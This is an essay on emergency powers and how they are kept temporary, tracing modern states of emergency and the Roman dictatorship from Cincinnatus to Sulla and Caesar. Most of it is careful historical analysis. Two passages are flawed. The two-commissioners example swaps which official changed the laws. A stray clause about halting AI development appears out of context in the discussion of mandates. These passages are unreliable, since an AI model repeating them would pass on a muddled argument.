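# Commissarial and sovereign dictatorship, and how emergency power is kept temporary

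## What temporary emergency power is

Emergency power is authority beyond the ordinary rules that a person or body receives or takes to meet a crisis such as an invasion, a revolt or an epidemic. Republics intend the holder to give it up once the danger has been dealt with, so that the ordinary rules apply again. The Roman Republic had an office for this purpose, the dictatorship, which lapsed after six months, and a "dictator" in Rome was originally its lawful holder. Most modern countries instead have the state of emergency, a declared legal condition in which a government holds emergency powers. According to *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a guide from International IDEA, an organisation that advises on constitution-writing, the government may typically suspend some rights (usually not all), set aside some checks on the executive, and even delay elections, in order to restore normality.

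*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt, finds such rules in about 90 percent of the world's constitutions. France adopted the first modern ones in 1795. They make little sense under an absolute monarch, who already has every power an emergency could add, so their history follows that of limited government. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 national governments declared one over COVID-19.

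### Why ordinary procedure can fail, and why the cure is dangerous

Constitutional government is slow on purpose. A new law needs debate and a vote, a search needs a warrant, and a prisoner can demand to see a judge. Each step gives somebody a chance to object, and in ordinary times the delay does less harm than the mistakes it prevents. During an invasion, the delay can do more harm. If the legislature needs three weeks to approve the requisition of trucks and the enemy needs four days to reach the capital, the city will be occupied before the legislature decides.

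In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Rossiter defended emergency power bluntly: "Wars are not won by debating societies." He was most concerned with war, rebellion and economic depression, and he saw two basic ways of meeting them. In a rebellion or an invasion, a military commander may take over the government of the threatened area. In a depression, the legislature may hand its lawmaking power to the executive, because it cannot pass emergency laws day by day. A government fighting a total war uses both methods. In every case the government gains powers and citizens lose rights, which Rossiter accepted only for the purpose of ending the crisis and restoring normal times. He called this constitutional dictatorship, meaning emergency rule that a constitution itself provides for and limits. He admitted that the phrase was a "rag-bag", and he also discussed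 under it some of Abraham Lincoln's actions in the American Civil War that had no legal authority.

Rossiter went further, claiming that no free state without some such method had survived its first real crisis. That is probably too strong if it means that the method must be in the constitution. Austria abolished its constitutional emergency provisions of 1934 and, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt, has never brought them back. They count only what is in the constitution, so a country without such provisions may still have emergency powers in ordinary statutes. The weaker claim that a state needs some way of acting fast is hard to dispute.

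Emergency power is dangerous because the means of ending a crisis can also be used to stay in office. A commander who can ban public meetings to stop a revolt can also ban a meeting that calls on him to resign. Powers to censor the enemy's sympathisers and clear rebels from the streets can likewise be used against critics and voters. Some leaders have used a state of emergency to dissolve the legislature, the body best placed to watch them, and by 2017 about 15 percent of emergency provisions explicitly forbade this.

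Emergency power can also outlast its crisis even if nobody plots to keep it. Levinson and Balkin, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (2010), an article that shares its title with Rossiter's book, describe the usual American sequence. The president announces a crisis and asks for new powers, and Congress grants them by statute. Congress usually doesn't repeal them, so a later president can use them, sometimes for a quite different purpose. Although Rossiter advocated emergency rule, he called its institutions "political and social dynamite". He thought that no democracy had used them extensively without some permanent change in how it was governed, and he knew of more than one case where somebody had turned them against the order they were meant to defend. He also conceded that Hitler could plead necessity as easily as Lincoln could. Citizens therefore cannot tell from a plea of necessity which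 kind of ruler is making it, and republics have had to look for limits that do not depend on the ruler's good faith.

### Four things that can be limited

A republic that wants emergency power to end can put a limit in four places:

- who declares that there is an emergency;
- what task the holder has to carry out;
- how long the power lasts;
- who decides that the emergency is over.

Bjørnskov and Voigt's longer list also covers who exercises the powers, what those powers are, and who checks that the holder uses them lawfully. These greatly affect how people fare during the emergency, but the four above bear more directly on whether it ends.

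The first is meant to keep the person who will gain the power from also declaring the emergency. Levinson and Balkin note that in Rome one institution declared the emergency and another person ruled during it. Modern practice has moved partly the other way. Among constitutions with emergency provisions, the share that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2017. This change is less worrying than it looks, because some heads of state are ceremonial and because the share of constitutions that require someone else to approve the declaration rose from 44 to 56 percent over the same period.

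Limiting the task is harder, because nobody can list future crises. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later supported the Nazi regime, built a theory of sovereignty on this difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he reasoned that since no one can foresee what an emergency will be or what it will take to end it, the law can at most settle who decides. The premise is sound, but it concerns rules written in advance. A legislature that grants emergency power after an invasion has begun knows what the crisis is and can name the task.

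A time limit is useful because it ends emergency power on a set date, without anyone having to judge whether the emergency is over. People may disagree about that for years when the threat is terrorism. But a crisis may outlast the date, so almost any time limit comes with some way of extending it.

Bjørnskov and Voigt think it reasonable for someone other than the holder of emergency power to decide when the emergency is over, since any emergency can slide into permanent autocracy. Schmitt (1926), in *Dictatorship*, a short encyclopedia-style article, describes an extreme case of the opposite arrangement. A revolutionary party seizes the state and promises to rule only until the people can freely express their will. The party itself decides when that day has come, and nobody else has any means of ending its rule.

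### Mandate, term, renewal and sunset clause

The *mandate* is the task for which somebody grants emergency power. The *term* is the longest the holder may keep that power without renewal, and a *renewal* is a new grant when the term ends. A *sunset clause* ends a law or a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. According to *Sunset clause*, an entry in the UK Parliament's glossary, legislators add one when they think Parliament should have a chance to reconsider a law after a fixed period.

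A sunset clause makes an emergency power lapse unless the government assembles a majority to renew it. Without such a clause, the power continues unless the people who want it to end can assemble a majority against a sitting government in the middle of a scare. The Congress that Levinson and Balkin describe can keep its old emergency statutes in force by leaving them alone.

The value of a time limit depends on how hard it is to renew. The International Law Association's 2025 committee report on human rights in emergencies finds that many constitutions set fixed limits which only a special procedure can extend, but that governments have frequently prolonged emergencies anyway. Such constitutions are still a minority. By Bjørnskov and Voigt's figures, just over a third of constitutions in 2017 set a fixed period that could be extended only with the legislature's approval, up from less than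 a fifth in 1979. In *Permanent Emergency*, published in a law review's online commentary, Johnson blames this kind of gap, arguing that constitution-writers take great care over how an emergency starts but mostly assume that it will end.

Israel, one of Johnson's own cases, fits that diagnosis only in part. It has been in a state of emergency since 1948, but it does have a rule for ending it, since the emergency lapses unless the Knesset, its parliament, votes to renew it. The Knesset keeps renewing it, partly because other legal directives are valid only during an emergency and would lapse with it. An expiry date gives legislators a chance to end an emergency but can't make them want to.

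### Suspending a law and changing it

The state of the law after emergency power ends depends on what the holder did to it. A suspended law stays on the books but isn't applied for a while, and when the suspension ends it applies again without having to be passed again. The writ of habeas corpus, for example, is a court order that a prisoner can use to make the government justify a detention. In April 1861 Lincoln authorised the army to suspend the writ along the route troops were taking to Washington. Prisoners lost its protection, but nobody had abolished the writ, so ending the suspension would be enough to restore it.

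A change to a law lasts until someone changes the law again. In France, several emergency measures outlasted the emergency in this way. After the terrorist attacks of 2015, the government declared a twelve-day state of emergency, which was renewed until 2017. Johnson recounts that just before it expired, parliament wrote several of the emergency measures into permanent law, including warrantless restrictions on people's movements and the power to close places of worship. The emergency ended, but *restoration*, meaning a return to the institutions and rights that existed before it, was incomplete. Parliament was entitled to pass this law, and voters could elect another parliament to repeal it.

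Changing the constitution itself is a larger step. Presidents, parliaments and courts hold their powers under a constitution, which limits them. Political theorists distinguish these powers from the power to make a constitution, which they call *constituent power*. In the classic account, by the French revolutionary writer Emmanuel Sieyès, it belongs to the nation and "is not subordinated to a previous constitution", in words Kalyvas quotes in *Constituent Power*. If an official who holds emergency power under a constitution breaks its rules, others can point to the breach. But somebody who successfully claims constituent power is not bound by any earlier rule, including any rule about when to give up power. This is one reason why some constitutions, as the International Law Association notes, forbid amendments during an emergency.

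### The same six months, twice

Suppose a republic appoints two officials on 1 March. For six months, each may issue decrees, command troops, suspend statutes and detain people without trial. The legislature instructs the first, a defence commissioner, to repel an invading army, and the second, a reform commissioner, to "reform the state".

By June the invaders have gone home. The defence commissioner has almost three months left in her term but nothing more to do under her mandate. If she issues a decree in July about how universities appoint professors, a judge can ask what it has to do with the invasion. When her powers end, the statutes she suspended apply again, and the legislature and the courts still exist, because her task gave her no reason to abolish them. If the invaders had still been in the country on 1 September, she would have needed a renewal, and she could have pointed to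 the foreign soldiers on the republic's territory, whose presence anyone can check.

No event can finish the reform commissioner's task in the same way, because a state can always use more reform. In April he decrees a new electoral law. In June he replaces the supreme court, and in July he sets up a new legislature and picks its members. All of this is arguably what he was told to do. The six-month limit and the bodies that would enforce it are also parts of the state he has to reform. By September he can get his renewal from the legislature he created, or he may not need renewal because he already holds the powerful presidency created by his new constitution.

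The six-month term limits the defence commissioner's whole effect on the state, but it limits only his time in office. Even if he is honest and leaves on the last day of August, the republic as it was on 1 March doesn't come back, because he changed its laws, while she only suspended them.

The example somewhat understates the danger posed by the defence commissioner. A mandate to "repel the invasion" can grow into one to "secure the frontier" and then to "root out the enemy's friends". She also commands troops, and would still command them under a clear mandate. But a clear mandate gives legislators, judges and her own officers a shared way to tell that she has overstayed, which they would otherwise have to debate while she watched them. The example may also be somewhat unfair to reformers, since a well-worded reform task can have a visible end. By Schmitt's account, the assembly that wrote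 Germany's Weimar Constitution in 1919 held state power without legal restriction, but only until that constitution came into force.

Schmitt defined dictatorship by the normal state of affairs it is supposed to restore or bring about. Commissarial dictatorship is meant to restore it, through delegated emergency rule that suspends parts of an existing constitution in order to save it. Sovereign dictatorship is meant to bring it about, through emergency rule that sets the existing constitution aside in order to create a new one in the people's name.

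Both definitions cover what the power is for, but neither explains why anyone would give it back. An official who commands an army can ignore the end of her term, the limits of her mandate and court orders, and so could anyone strong enough to enforce a halt to AI development. Yet people in that position have often left office when their terms ended, and a few, like the Roman Cincinnatus, left early.

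## The Roman dictatorship to 202 BC

Roman dictators normally gave up their power, and Cincinnatus is famous for doing so early. Between 501 and 202 BC the Romans appointed a dictator about 85 times, and none of these men used the office to take over the state.

In ordinary times Rome had no single head of government. Each year voters elected two consuls, who commanded the armies and could veto each other. They also elected lesser magistrates, who largely ran their own departments. The senate, a council of leading men, advised the magistrates, who usually followed its advice but did not have to. The plebs, the citizens outside the old aristocracy, had their own officials, the tribunes, who could obstruct other officials on their behalf. Dividing power this way made it hard for anyone to become king, but also hard to respond to a sudden invasion. The Romans could get around this difficulty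 by appointing a dictator, who took sole charge of a specific problem.

### From nomination to resignation

The Republic had no written constitution, so the historian Bret Devereaux, in *Collections*, works out the rules of the dictatorship from what the eighty-odd dictators did. Normally, the senate first advised the consuls to appoint a dictator. The consuls could refuse, but Devereaux knows of only one refusal, in 431 BC, when the tribunes made them give way. One consul then named the dictator. If the consuls could not agree on a man, they drew lots for the right to choose.

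A consul could name anyone dictator except himself. If he wanted the office, he had to persuade his colleague to name him. He might also have to appoint a man he could hardly bear to name. In *Ab urbe condita*, the history of Rome that preserves most of these stories, Livy says the senate asked a consul called Fabius to nominate Lucius Papirius. Fabius stared at the ground and walked away without answering. At midnight, the traditional hour, he named Papirius, and when the senate's envoys thanked him for his self-control, he still said nothing.

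In 249 BC the senate told the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher to appoint a dictator because he had bungled his command. He chose his freedman, Claudius Glicia, who as a former slave could not have stood for any regular magistracy. Glicia had to step down, but his name went into the official list of dictators because the appointment was valid.

An old assembly, the *comitia curiata*, might then vote the dictator *imperium*, the power to command armies and hold courts. Devereaux considers this vote little more than a formality and knows of no case in which the assembly refused. The dictator chose a deputy, the master of the horse, whom he could not dismiss and whose office ended with his own. An official's rank was shown by the number of his lictors, attendants who carried bundles of rods. A consul had twelve and a dictator twenty-four, or perhaps only twelve inside the city. According to Plutarch's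 life of Fabius, an ancient law forbade a dictator to ride a horse in the field without permission. One explanation Plutarch offers is that the Romans wanted the dictator, whose power was otherwise as great as a tyrant's, to depend visibly on the people in at least one respect.

The dictator resigned once he had completed his task. The consuls had stayed in office throughout and carried on.

The senate and a consul decided that there was an emergency, and the dictator decided when it was over. The one exception was that he had to resign if his appointment turned out to be faulty, usually because of a problem with the religious signs. Lucius Veturius Philo resigned for this reason in 217 BC, after fourteen days.

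### The mandate

Each dictator took office for a stated purpose, the *causa*, or mandate. The sources preserve several:

- *rei gerundae causa*, "for the business to be done", which in practice meant a war and was the most common;
- *comitiorum habendorum causa*, to hold the elections when both consuls were away;
- *seditionis sedandae causa*, to quell sedition, with only one clear case, in 368 BC;
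- *clavi figendi causa*, to hammer a ritual nail into the wall of a temple as a protection against plague;
- *senatus legendi causa*, to enrol new senators, which happened once.

A few other dictators presided over festivals or games. The nail rite needed someone with *imperium*, and its first securely dated use was in 363 BC. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* recounts from Livy that older men remembered then that a dictator had once ended a plague by driving a nail.

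Cicero, writing in the first century BC, said the dictatorship was for an especially serious war or civil disorder. The historian Tim Cornell, whose argument Key to Umbria summarises, thinks the Romans rarely used it that way even in its heyday, from 363 to 300 BC. Often they just needed another senior magistrate for a particular job.

Within his mandate a dictator had almost complete power, but he could not abolish the other offices or make a law by himself, although he could propose one to an assembly. His powers also did not clearly extend to matters outside the mandate. Devereaux's example of this last limit is Manius Valerius, who became dictator in 494 BC, when Rome faced a foreign war and unrest among the plebs at the same time. Valerius won the war and then urged the senate to compromise with the plebs, but the senate refused. He told the senators that he could not settle the internal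 quarrel with a dictator's powers, and he resigned early, to the applause of the people. He may have been respecting the limits of his mandate or embarrassing the senate, but either way he did not try to impose the compromise by force.

In 216 BC Hannibal, the Carthaginian general who had invaded Italy, destroyed a Roman army at Cannae and killed so many senators that the senate needed refilling. Rome appointed Marcus Fabius Buteo dictator to choose new senators, although another dictator was already in charge of the war. Buteo's task had a clear end, and he resigned as soon as he had drawn up the list.

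The limit on lawmaking did not always stop dictators from changing the constitution. The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar found seven who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government, though they did so through the assemblies and needed the voters' agreement. Mandates could also grow. According to a 2022 review of *Dictator*, Mark Wilson's book on the office, some dictators received an extra military task, and others stayed to hold elections or propose laws. The senate usually added these tasks. The additions worked much like a modern renewal, except that the dictator received another job to finish instead of more months.

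### Cincinnatus, and how much Livy could know

In 458 BC the Aequi, a neighbouring people, surrounded the consul Minucius and his army in their camp. Five horsemen escaped before the ring closed and brought the news to Rome. According to Livy, the Romans recalled the other consul, judged him unequal to the emergency, and decided to appoint a dictator. The senate's envoys found Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus digging a ditch or ploughing on his four-acre farm, and he sent his wife to fetch his toga so that he would be properly dressed to hear them.

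Cincinnatus marched out, surrounded the besiegers and attacked them from one side while the trapped army attacked from the other. He let the defeated Aequi go after making them walk under a yoke of spears. He made Minucius give up the consulship and serve as a staff officer. Livy reports that Cincinnatus resigned on the sixteenth day, though he could have held the office for six months.

Cincinnatus, the model of selfless emergency rule, would have resigned even sooner but for a trial that involved his family and had nothing to do with the Aequi. The defendant, Marcus Volscius, had given evidence against Cincinnatus's son. The tribunes would normally have blocked the trial, but they feared the dictator. Cincinnatus spent his last few days in office on the matter and resigned after Volscius went into exile.

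Cincinnatus became dictator for the second time in 439 BC, when the senate believed that Spurius Maelius, a rich man popular with the poor, was plotting to make himself king. The consul complained that the laws on appeal constrained him and asked for someone "unshackled by the laws", in Roberts's 1912 translation of Livy. Cincinnatus, now about eighty, accepted reluctantly. His master of the horse, Servilius Ahala, summoned Maelius, who fled into the crowd, begging the plebs to protect him. Servilius caught and killed him. Cincinnatus congratulated Servilius and told the people that the killing was lawful even if Maelius was innocent of treason, because he had ignored the summons.

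Devereaux says this dictatorship lasted 21 days, but the figure may belong to another dictator's term. Livy says that Titus Quinctius, a later dictator from the same clan, captured the town of Praeneste and resigned on the twentieth day. An old biographical dictionary's entry on *Cincinnatus, Lucius Quintius* credits Cincinnatus with the victory over Praeneste and says he resigned 21 days after it. Someone seems to have confused the two men. However long Cincinnatus served, his prompt resignation did not protect Maelius, who never had a trial.

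All of this comes from writers who lived centuries later. Livy was born in 59 BC, four hundred years after the siege. In *Aims and Methods of Legal History* (announced by Legal History Blog in 2023 as *Roman Dictatorship: Emergency Government and the Limits of Legality*), the legal theorist Lukas van den Berge points out that Livy mainly wanted to give readers examples of good and bad character, but adds that scholars increasingly think much of Livy reflects real events. The rescue of 458 is still doubtful because it closely resembles one in 217 BC, when a dictator also saved a Roman commander called Minucius. Some historians regard the whole campaign of 458 as fiction.

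The rescue of 217 is better attested, though the sources disagree on some details. Quintus Fabius Maximus became dictator after Hannibal's first victories in Italy. He avoided battle and tried to wear the invaders down, but Marcus Minucius, his master of the horse, was less patient. Plutarch says that Fabius chose Minucius, while Devereaux says that the people forced the choice on Fabius by law. The people later passed another law that made Minucius's powers equal to Fabius's, so voters could evidently change a dictatorship while it was in force. In this case the change was a mistake, because Minucius got into trouble at Geronium and Fabius had to rescue him. The Romans soon abandoned Fabius's strategy, and the following year they lost at Cannae.

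### Eighty-five dictatorships, or sixty-six

Devereaux counts about 85 dictatorships before the end of 202 BC, held by roughly 70 men, and finds that none of them seized control of the state or took part in a major violent insurrection. Wilson's *Dictator* (2021), the most detailed modern study of the office, also counts at least 85. However, the review of his book refers to 66 cases and says that only one dictator tried to stay in office beyond his mandate.

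The larger number covers every recorded appointment. The smaller one comes up in a discussion of how dictators treated their mandates, so it probably leaves out those about whom the sources preserve little more than a name and a task. It is also close to the number of men who held the office, since several served more than once, and the reviewer may be counting men. On either reading, the claim that nobody seized the state is the sturdier one. A coup would hardly have escaped notice, but a dictator who lingered for a month might have. (Van den Berge counts 88 dictatorships in the same period. Historians differ over which doubtful names to accept.)

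The record also somewhat overstates how safe the office was. Dictators appointed only to hold an election or hammer in a nail had neither the army nor the time to seize power. The Romans appointed twelve dictators to hold elections during their first war with Carthage and eight more during the second. These appointments belong in the total, but they barely tested whether a dictator would abuse the office. Before 264 BC, though, most dictators did lead armies, so there were still dozens of occasions when an ambitious man would have had the soldiers and the rank to try.

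### Was there a six-month limit?

Most accounts of the dictatorship say a dictator could serve at most six months. Livy and the Greek historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus report this limit for the first dictators. Theodor Mommsen, the nineteenth-century German scholar whose work on Roman constitutional law still dominates the subject, treated the limit as absolute and added that a dictator's power also ended when the consul who had named him left office.

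Wilson thinks the six-month limit is largely a myth. According to the review, he accepts that the first dictators may have had such a limit, but argues that it fell into disuse after they set the example of resigning as soon as their task was done. He points to dictators who stayed longer than six months, and argues that Sulla, who revived the office in 82 BC, would not have risked invalidating everything he did by breaking a known rule. The legal historian Marc de Wilde had earlier reached a similar conclusion. Van den Berge reports de Wilde's finding that six of 94 recorded dictators went well past six months, and that no surviving source treats this as controversial.

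These arguments vary in strength. Sulla had just won a civil war, and it is hard to see who would have invalidated his acts. Because the sources are so late, their silence about the six long dictatorships is weak evidence. Some long dictatorships may never have happened. The official list has four "dictator years", in which dictators supposedly governed in place of consuls, but Cornell called these "a blatant antiquarian fabrication". Buteo reportedly complained that it was irregular to give six months of power to a dictator who had not been appointed for a war. His complaint is evidence against a general six-month rule, but it also suggests that six months was normal for a war.

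The best evidence for Wilson's view is that many dictators left early. Cincinnatus resigned on the sixteenth day because the Aequi were clearly beaten. A fixed term, if there was one, could only have mattered to dictators whose tasks dragged on, and a few of them seem to have stayed past it without anyone objecting. So dictatorships probably stayed short mostly because of the mandate, not the six-month limit that later writers credited.

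### Why dictators gave the power back

A dictator commanded an army, so his mandate constrained him only if he obeyed it. Devereaux gives a mostly material explanation for why dictators did so, arguing that they "simply lacked the tools" to overthrow the state. Their soldiers were citizen militiamen who also voted in the assemblies, so a dictator who wanted to abolish the assemblies would have had to persuade the voters to agree. He also had only a few months to win the army's personal loyalty.

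The point about the militia seems right to me only as far as it goes.

 

In Livy's account, the army that Cincinnatus rescued in 458 voted him a gold crown and saluted him as its patron, although he had given it none of the plunder and had known it for about a day. If soldiers could become that devoted so quickly, a short command did little to prevent a dictator from winning an army's loyalty. The reviewer of Wilson's book also thinks it debatable that early dictators had no loyal army. But being grateful to a general is very different from being willing to march on one's own city for him, and a militiaman who did so could lose his farm and his vote.

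The other magistrates kept their offices under a dictator and could also refuse to cooperate with one who overstayed. Devereaux emphasizes the tribunes, who were outside the dictator's authority and by the third century BC had strong powers of obstruction. The evidence for these checks is weaker in earlier periods. Fear kept the tribunes quiet at the trial of Volscius, and Cincinnatus was able to make a consul step down. But when the dictator Papirius tried to punish his master of the horse, the accused man's side appealed to the tribunes and the people, who had, in the words Livy gives the speaker, "more power and authority than your Dictatorship". Elsewhere Livy says that the dictator's powers had "always been above controversy", and Van den Berge likewise holds that no other office could check a dictator's decisions. The tribunes probably became a serious check only late in the office's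 history.

These obstacles help to explain why no dictator seized the state, but not why a man with five months left would resign. Devereaux attributes this to ambition. The term was so short that a dictator gained little by serving all of it, whereas solving the crisis and leaving conspicuously early earned him a reputation he could use for the rest of his career. This explanation fits the early resignations well, but it depends on the dictator having a career to return to and on other Romans admiring the gesture.

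De Wilde gives that admiration a central role in *The Dictator's Trust* (2012). He argues that informal constraints, as well as formal ones such as the six-month limit, kept dictators from turning the office against the constitution. The most important was *fides*, meaning good faith or trustworthiness. Van den Berge, who follows de Wilde, explains that the Romans treated *fides* as a legal, moral and religious duty. They worshipped it as a goddess with a temple on the Capitol, and in 150 BC they prosecuted a general for breaking faith with tribes in Spain. A dictator who refused to give up power would have broken a trust that Roman society took seriously.

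Whether dictators stepped down because of a norm or because they could not have kept power is hard to test. Much of the evidence for the norm consists of stories Livy told to promote it, and people who lack the means to seize power will look virtuous whether they are or not. Each explanation also strengthens the other, since a norm against overstaying is easier to keep when nobody could get away with breaking it, and magistrates are more likely to resist an overstaying dictator when they all agree that he has done wrong. Van den Berge thinks the informal constraints probably mattered more, but the Roman cases cannot show which did, because dictators faced both at once for three centuries.

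### Why the Romans stopped

After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictator for about 120 years. They stopped because they had found other ways to do the dictator's work, not because the office had failed. Rome's wars moved from Italy to Spain, Greece, Africa and Syria, where a defeat did not put the city in immediate danger and a campaign could last for years. An official appointed for one short task was of little use there. The senate sent promagistrates, commanders who held a consul's or praetor's power without holding the office. Several could serve at once, each commanding in his own war.

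This also left a consul free to stay in Rome and hold the elections, so the Romans no longer needed dictators to hold them either. Wilson adds a political reason. The senate had come out of the war with Hannibal stronger and more used to governing collectively, and its members were reluctant to give the most serious tasks to one man.

Like a dictator, a promagistrate had a single assigned task and, inside his province, hardly anyone to check him. But he had no tradition of resigning as soon as the task was done, and he might command the same soldiers for years, far from the tribunes and the voters.

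## Sulla and Caesar, 82 to 44 BC

Lucius Cornelius Sulla was a commander of this kind. By 88 BC he had led Roman troops for three years running and had become consul. When his enemies in Rome took away the command he was due to hold the next year, he marched on the city with soldiers who had just fought a siege under him. He spent the following years at war in the East, landed in Italy with the same army in 83, and defeated the government in a civil war. In late 82 he became dictator, the first since 202 BC. Devereaux thinks that Sulla, and later Julius Caesar, held "a new office, wearing the name of an old office".

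### How Sulla became dictator

A consul normally named the dictator, but both consuls of 82 were dead. By old custom, the senate then chose an *interrex*, who held office for five days solely to hold an election for new consuls. Appian, in *Civil Wars*, a Greek history from the second century AD, says the senate chose Lucius Valerius Flaccus and expected him to call the election soon. Sulla instead wrote to Flaccus, telling him to propose to the people a dictator who would serve for no fixed time, until Rome, Italy and the whole government were stable again. At the end of the letter Sulla offered his own services.

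The voters passed the proposal, which became the *lex Valeria*, or Valerian law. According to Devereaux, almost every step was irregular. The senate had not asked for a dictator, an interrex had no authority to propose one, and Flaccus used the wrong assembly. But nobody was in a position to object. Around this time Sulla made the senate meet within earshot of his soldiers as they killed six thousand prisoners. Appian says the Romans welcomed the vote as "an image and semblance of freedom". Plutarch leaves out the vote and says that Sulla "proclaimed himself dictator" (*Life of Sulla*, 33).

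Sulla already controlled the city when he sought the title of dictator. Mommsen argues, in a chapter that appears online as Ellopos' *Sulla Regent of Rome*, that he wanted it because a proconsul had only military power. To impose reforms on friends as well as enemies, Sulla needed an authority that looked as constitutional as possible.

Sulla had a new mandate, *legibus scribundis et rei publicae constituendae*, roughly "to write laws and set the republic in order". The last verb can mean either putting something back in order or setting it up in the first place. The table compares his position with that of the earlier dictators.

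| | Dictators to 202 BC | Sulla |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A consul named him, usually on the senate's advice | An interrex named him under the lex Valeria |
| Mandate | One stated task, most often a war | To write laws and set the republic in order |
| Term | Six months by tradition, though historians dispute the rule | None |
| Laws | He could propose them to an assembly | His own decrees had the force of law |
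| Senate | Buteo added members in 216 BC but thought he had no right to remove any | He could add and expel members |
| Tribunes | They could obstruct him, at least by the third century | They could not block his acts |

Plutarch adds that Sulla received immunity for everything he had already done. He could also put people to death, confiscate property, found or demolish cities, and hand out kingdoms.

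The lack of a fixed term was less of a break with custom than it looks. Vervaet (2018), in *The Date, Modalities and Legacy of Sulla's Abdication of His Dictatorship*, explains that yearly offices such as the consulship lapsed automatically, while a dictator stayed in office until he formally resigned, which custom obliged him to do once he had finished his task. Vervaet thinks the Valerian law kept this duty, since a mandate to set the republic in order implies that it will one day be in order, but only Sulla could decide when it was.

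### The proscriptions and the new laws

People remember Sulla mostly for the proscriptions, lists of named enemies whom anyone could kill and whose property the state sold. Appian counts ninety senators, fifteen former consuls and 2,600 knights (the wealthy class below the senators) among those Sulla killed or banished. The Roman historian Velleius Paterculus, in a passage that appears as Sententiae Antiquae's *Sulla As Dictator and the Evils of Civil War*, treats the proscriptions as a use of Sulla's power as dictator. Wilson disagrees in *Dictator*, pointing out that Sulla began them while still a proconsul and that his dictatorship dealt mainly with reform.

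Wilson's order of events fits well with the clause that gave Sulla immunity for his past acts. But the proscriptions did not end when Sulla became dictator. Cicero, whom Vervaet quotes, says the law on proscriptions allowed them, and the sales of property, until 1 June 81, about six months later. So Sulla's army gave him the power to kill his opponents, and the dictatorship later made the killings legal.

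As dictator, Sulla let the voters elect consuls for 81, but he outranked them and went about with twenty-four lictors and a large bodyguard. He required men to serve as quaestor, the most junior of the main magistrates, before becoming praetor, and as praetor before becoming consul. They also had to wait ten years before holding the same office again. He barred tribunes from ever holding another office, so ambitious men stopped wanting to be tribunes. He also added about 300 knights to the senate, putting each to a popular vote.

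Sulla also took measures to protect himself. He freed more than 10,000 slaves of proscribed men and made them citizens, all named Cornelius after him. He gave land around Italy to the soldiers of twenty-three legions. Appian says Sulla wanted the freedmen as people in the city who would always be ready to obey him, and the settled soldiers as a similar safeguard in the rest of Italy.

Quintus Lucretius Ofella had captured the town of Praeneste for Sulla and thought this entitled him to stand for consul without having been quaestor or praetor. Sulla told him to stop. When Ofella came into the forum anyway with a crowd of supporters, Sulla sent a centurion to kill him and, according to Plutarch, watched from the temple of Castor. Appian says Sulla then told the people about a farmer who twice stopped ploughing to pick fleas out of his shirt, and the third time burned the shirt. Wilson compares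 the killing with the one that Cincinnatus's master of the horse carried out in 439 BC, although Sulla was defending a rule that he had only just written.

### Sulla resigns

Historians disagree by up to two years about when Sulla gave up the dictatorship. François Hinard proposes 1 June 81, which would mean that even Sulla kept to the traditional six months. Vervaet argues for the beginning of 79, and his case seems stronger. Appian states that Sulla was both dictator and consul in 80. Cicero defended a man called Roscius that year and later boasted that he had done so against Sulla's domination. Inscriptions from 80 call Sulla only consul, but Vervaet plausibly suggests that once most of his laws were in place, Sulla wanted people to see him governing as an ordinary consul with a colleague, so he played down the dictatorship until he was ready to resign.

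Appian describes the resignation with amazement. Sulla offered to explain his actions to anyone who asked, dismissed his lictors and bodyguard, and walked around the forum with a few friends. Only a boy dared to insult him, and followed him all the way home. Sulla put up with it, but remarked that the boy would stop the next man who held such power from giving it up. The remark may have been invented, since Appian knew what Caesar had done. The elections that followed seem to have been free. Marcus Aemilius Lepidus, whom Sulla opposed, won a consulship for 78, and Sulla only scolded Pompey, the general who had campaigned for Lepidus.

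Appian thought Sulla was tired of war and power and liked the countryside. He also explains why Sulla could resign without putting himself at his enemies' mercy. Around Italy there were 120,000 men who had recently served under Sulla and received land and money, and the 10,000 Cornelii were still in the city. These men had taken part in what he did, and they counted on his safety to protect them from punishment.

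Devereaux says that Sulla's former lieutenants had repealed key parts of his settlement before he died in 78, but this looks too early for the most important parts. According to Attalus, an online chronology of the ancient sources, Lepidus was only proposing to undo Sulla's laws in 78. The tribunes recovered their full powers in 70, under Pompey and Crassus, who had both been Sulla's generals. Sulla's limits on the tribunes, which were his main protection against popular politicians, had lasted about a decade, though other measures survived longer.

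### Caesar's five appointments

Sulla also made people hate the dictatorship. In October 54 BC, when a bribery scandal was delaying the consular elections, Cicero wrote to a friend of "a whiff of dictatorship in the air". Burden-Strevens, in *The Republican Dictatorship*, points out that Cicero reported such fears before he linked them to Pompey by name, so people probably feared the office itself as well as the man. Pompey declined the dictatorship and became sole consul in 52 instead.

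The old dictatorship was also too limited for the empire. Burden-Strevens cites a speech that the historian Cassius Dio attributes to a senator in 67 BC, when pirates were disrupting the Mediterranean. The senator suggests appointing a dictator, but only for six months and only inside Italy, which would have been useless against pirates. Pompey instead received a special command for three years.

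Caesar held one of these long commands, in Gaul, from 58 to 50 BC. In 49 he marched on Rome, as Sulla had done, and over the next five years he received the dictatorship five times. The dates below follow SPQRome's *Julius Caesar (cos. 59)*, which reproduces the entries in T. R. S. Broughton's catalogue of Roman magistrates.

| Start | Length granted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 49 BC | No length recorded | Caesar resigned after eleven days |
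| 48 BC, probably late October | One year | It probably lapsed in 47 |
| 46 BC, probably late April | Ten years, as a series of yearly dictatorships | The first year ended in April 45 |
| April 45 BC | The second year of the ten | The perpetual dictatorship replaced it |
| 44 BC, between 26 January and 15 February | Perpetual | Assassins killed him on 15 March |

Caesar's first dictatorship was the most like the old ones. He held the elections for the next year, eased debts, recalled exiles and resigned. Plutarch says in *Life of Caesar* that the senate appointed him. Cassius Dio says in *Roman History*, 41.36, that the praetor Lepidus, son of Sulla's opponent, named him after putting the matter to the people, and Broughton follows this version. Dio adds that Caesar could easily give up the title because he still had the army.

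Caesar's second dictatorship followed his victory over Pompey at Pharsalus. Plutarch and Cassius Dio say that nobody had been dictator for a whole year before, but they must mean that nobody had been appointed for a full year at the outset. The augurs, the priests who interpreted the gods' signs, objected that Mark Antony could not be master of the horse for more than six months. People laughed at them because they had already accepted a dictator for a year.

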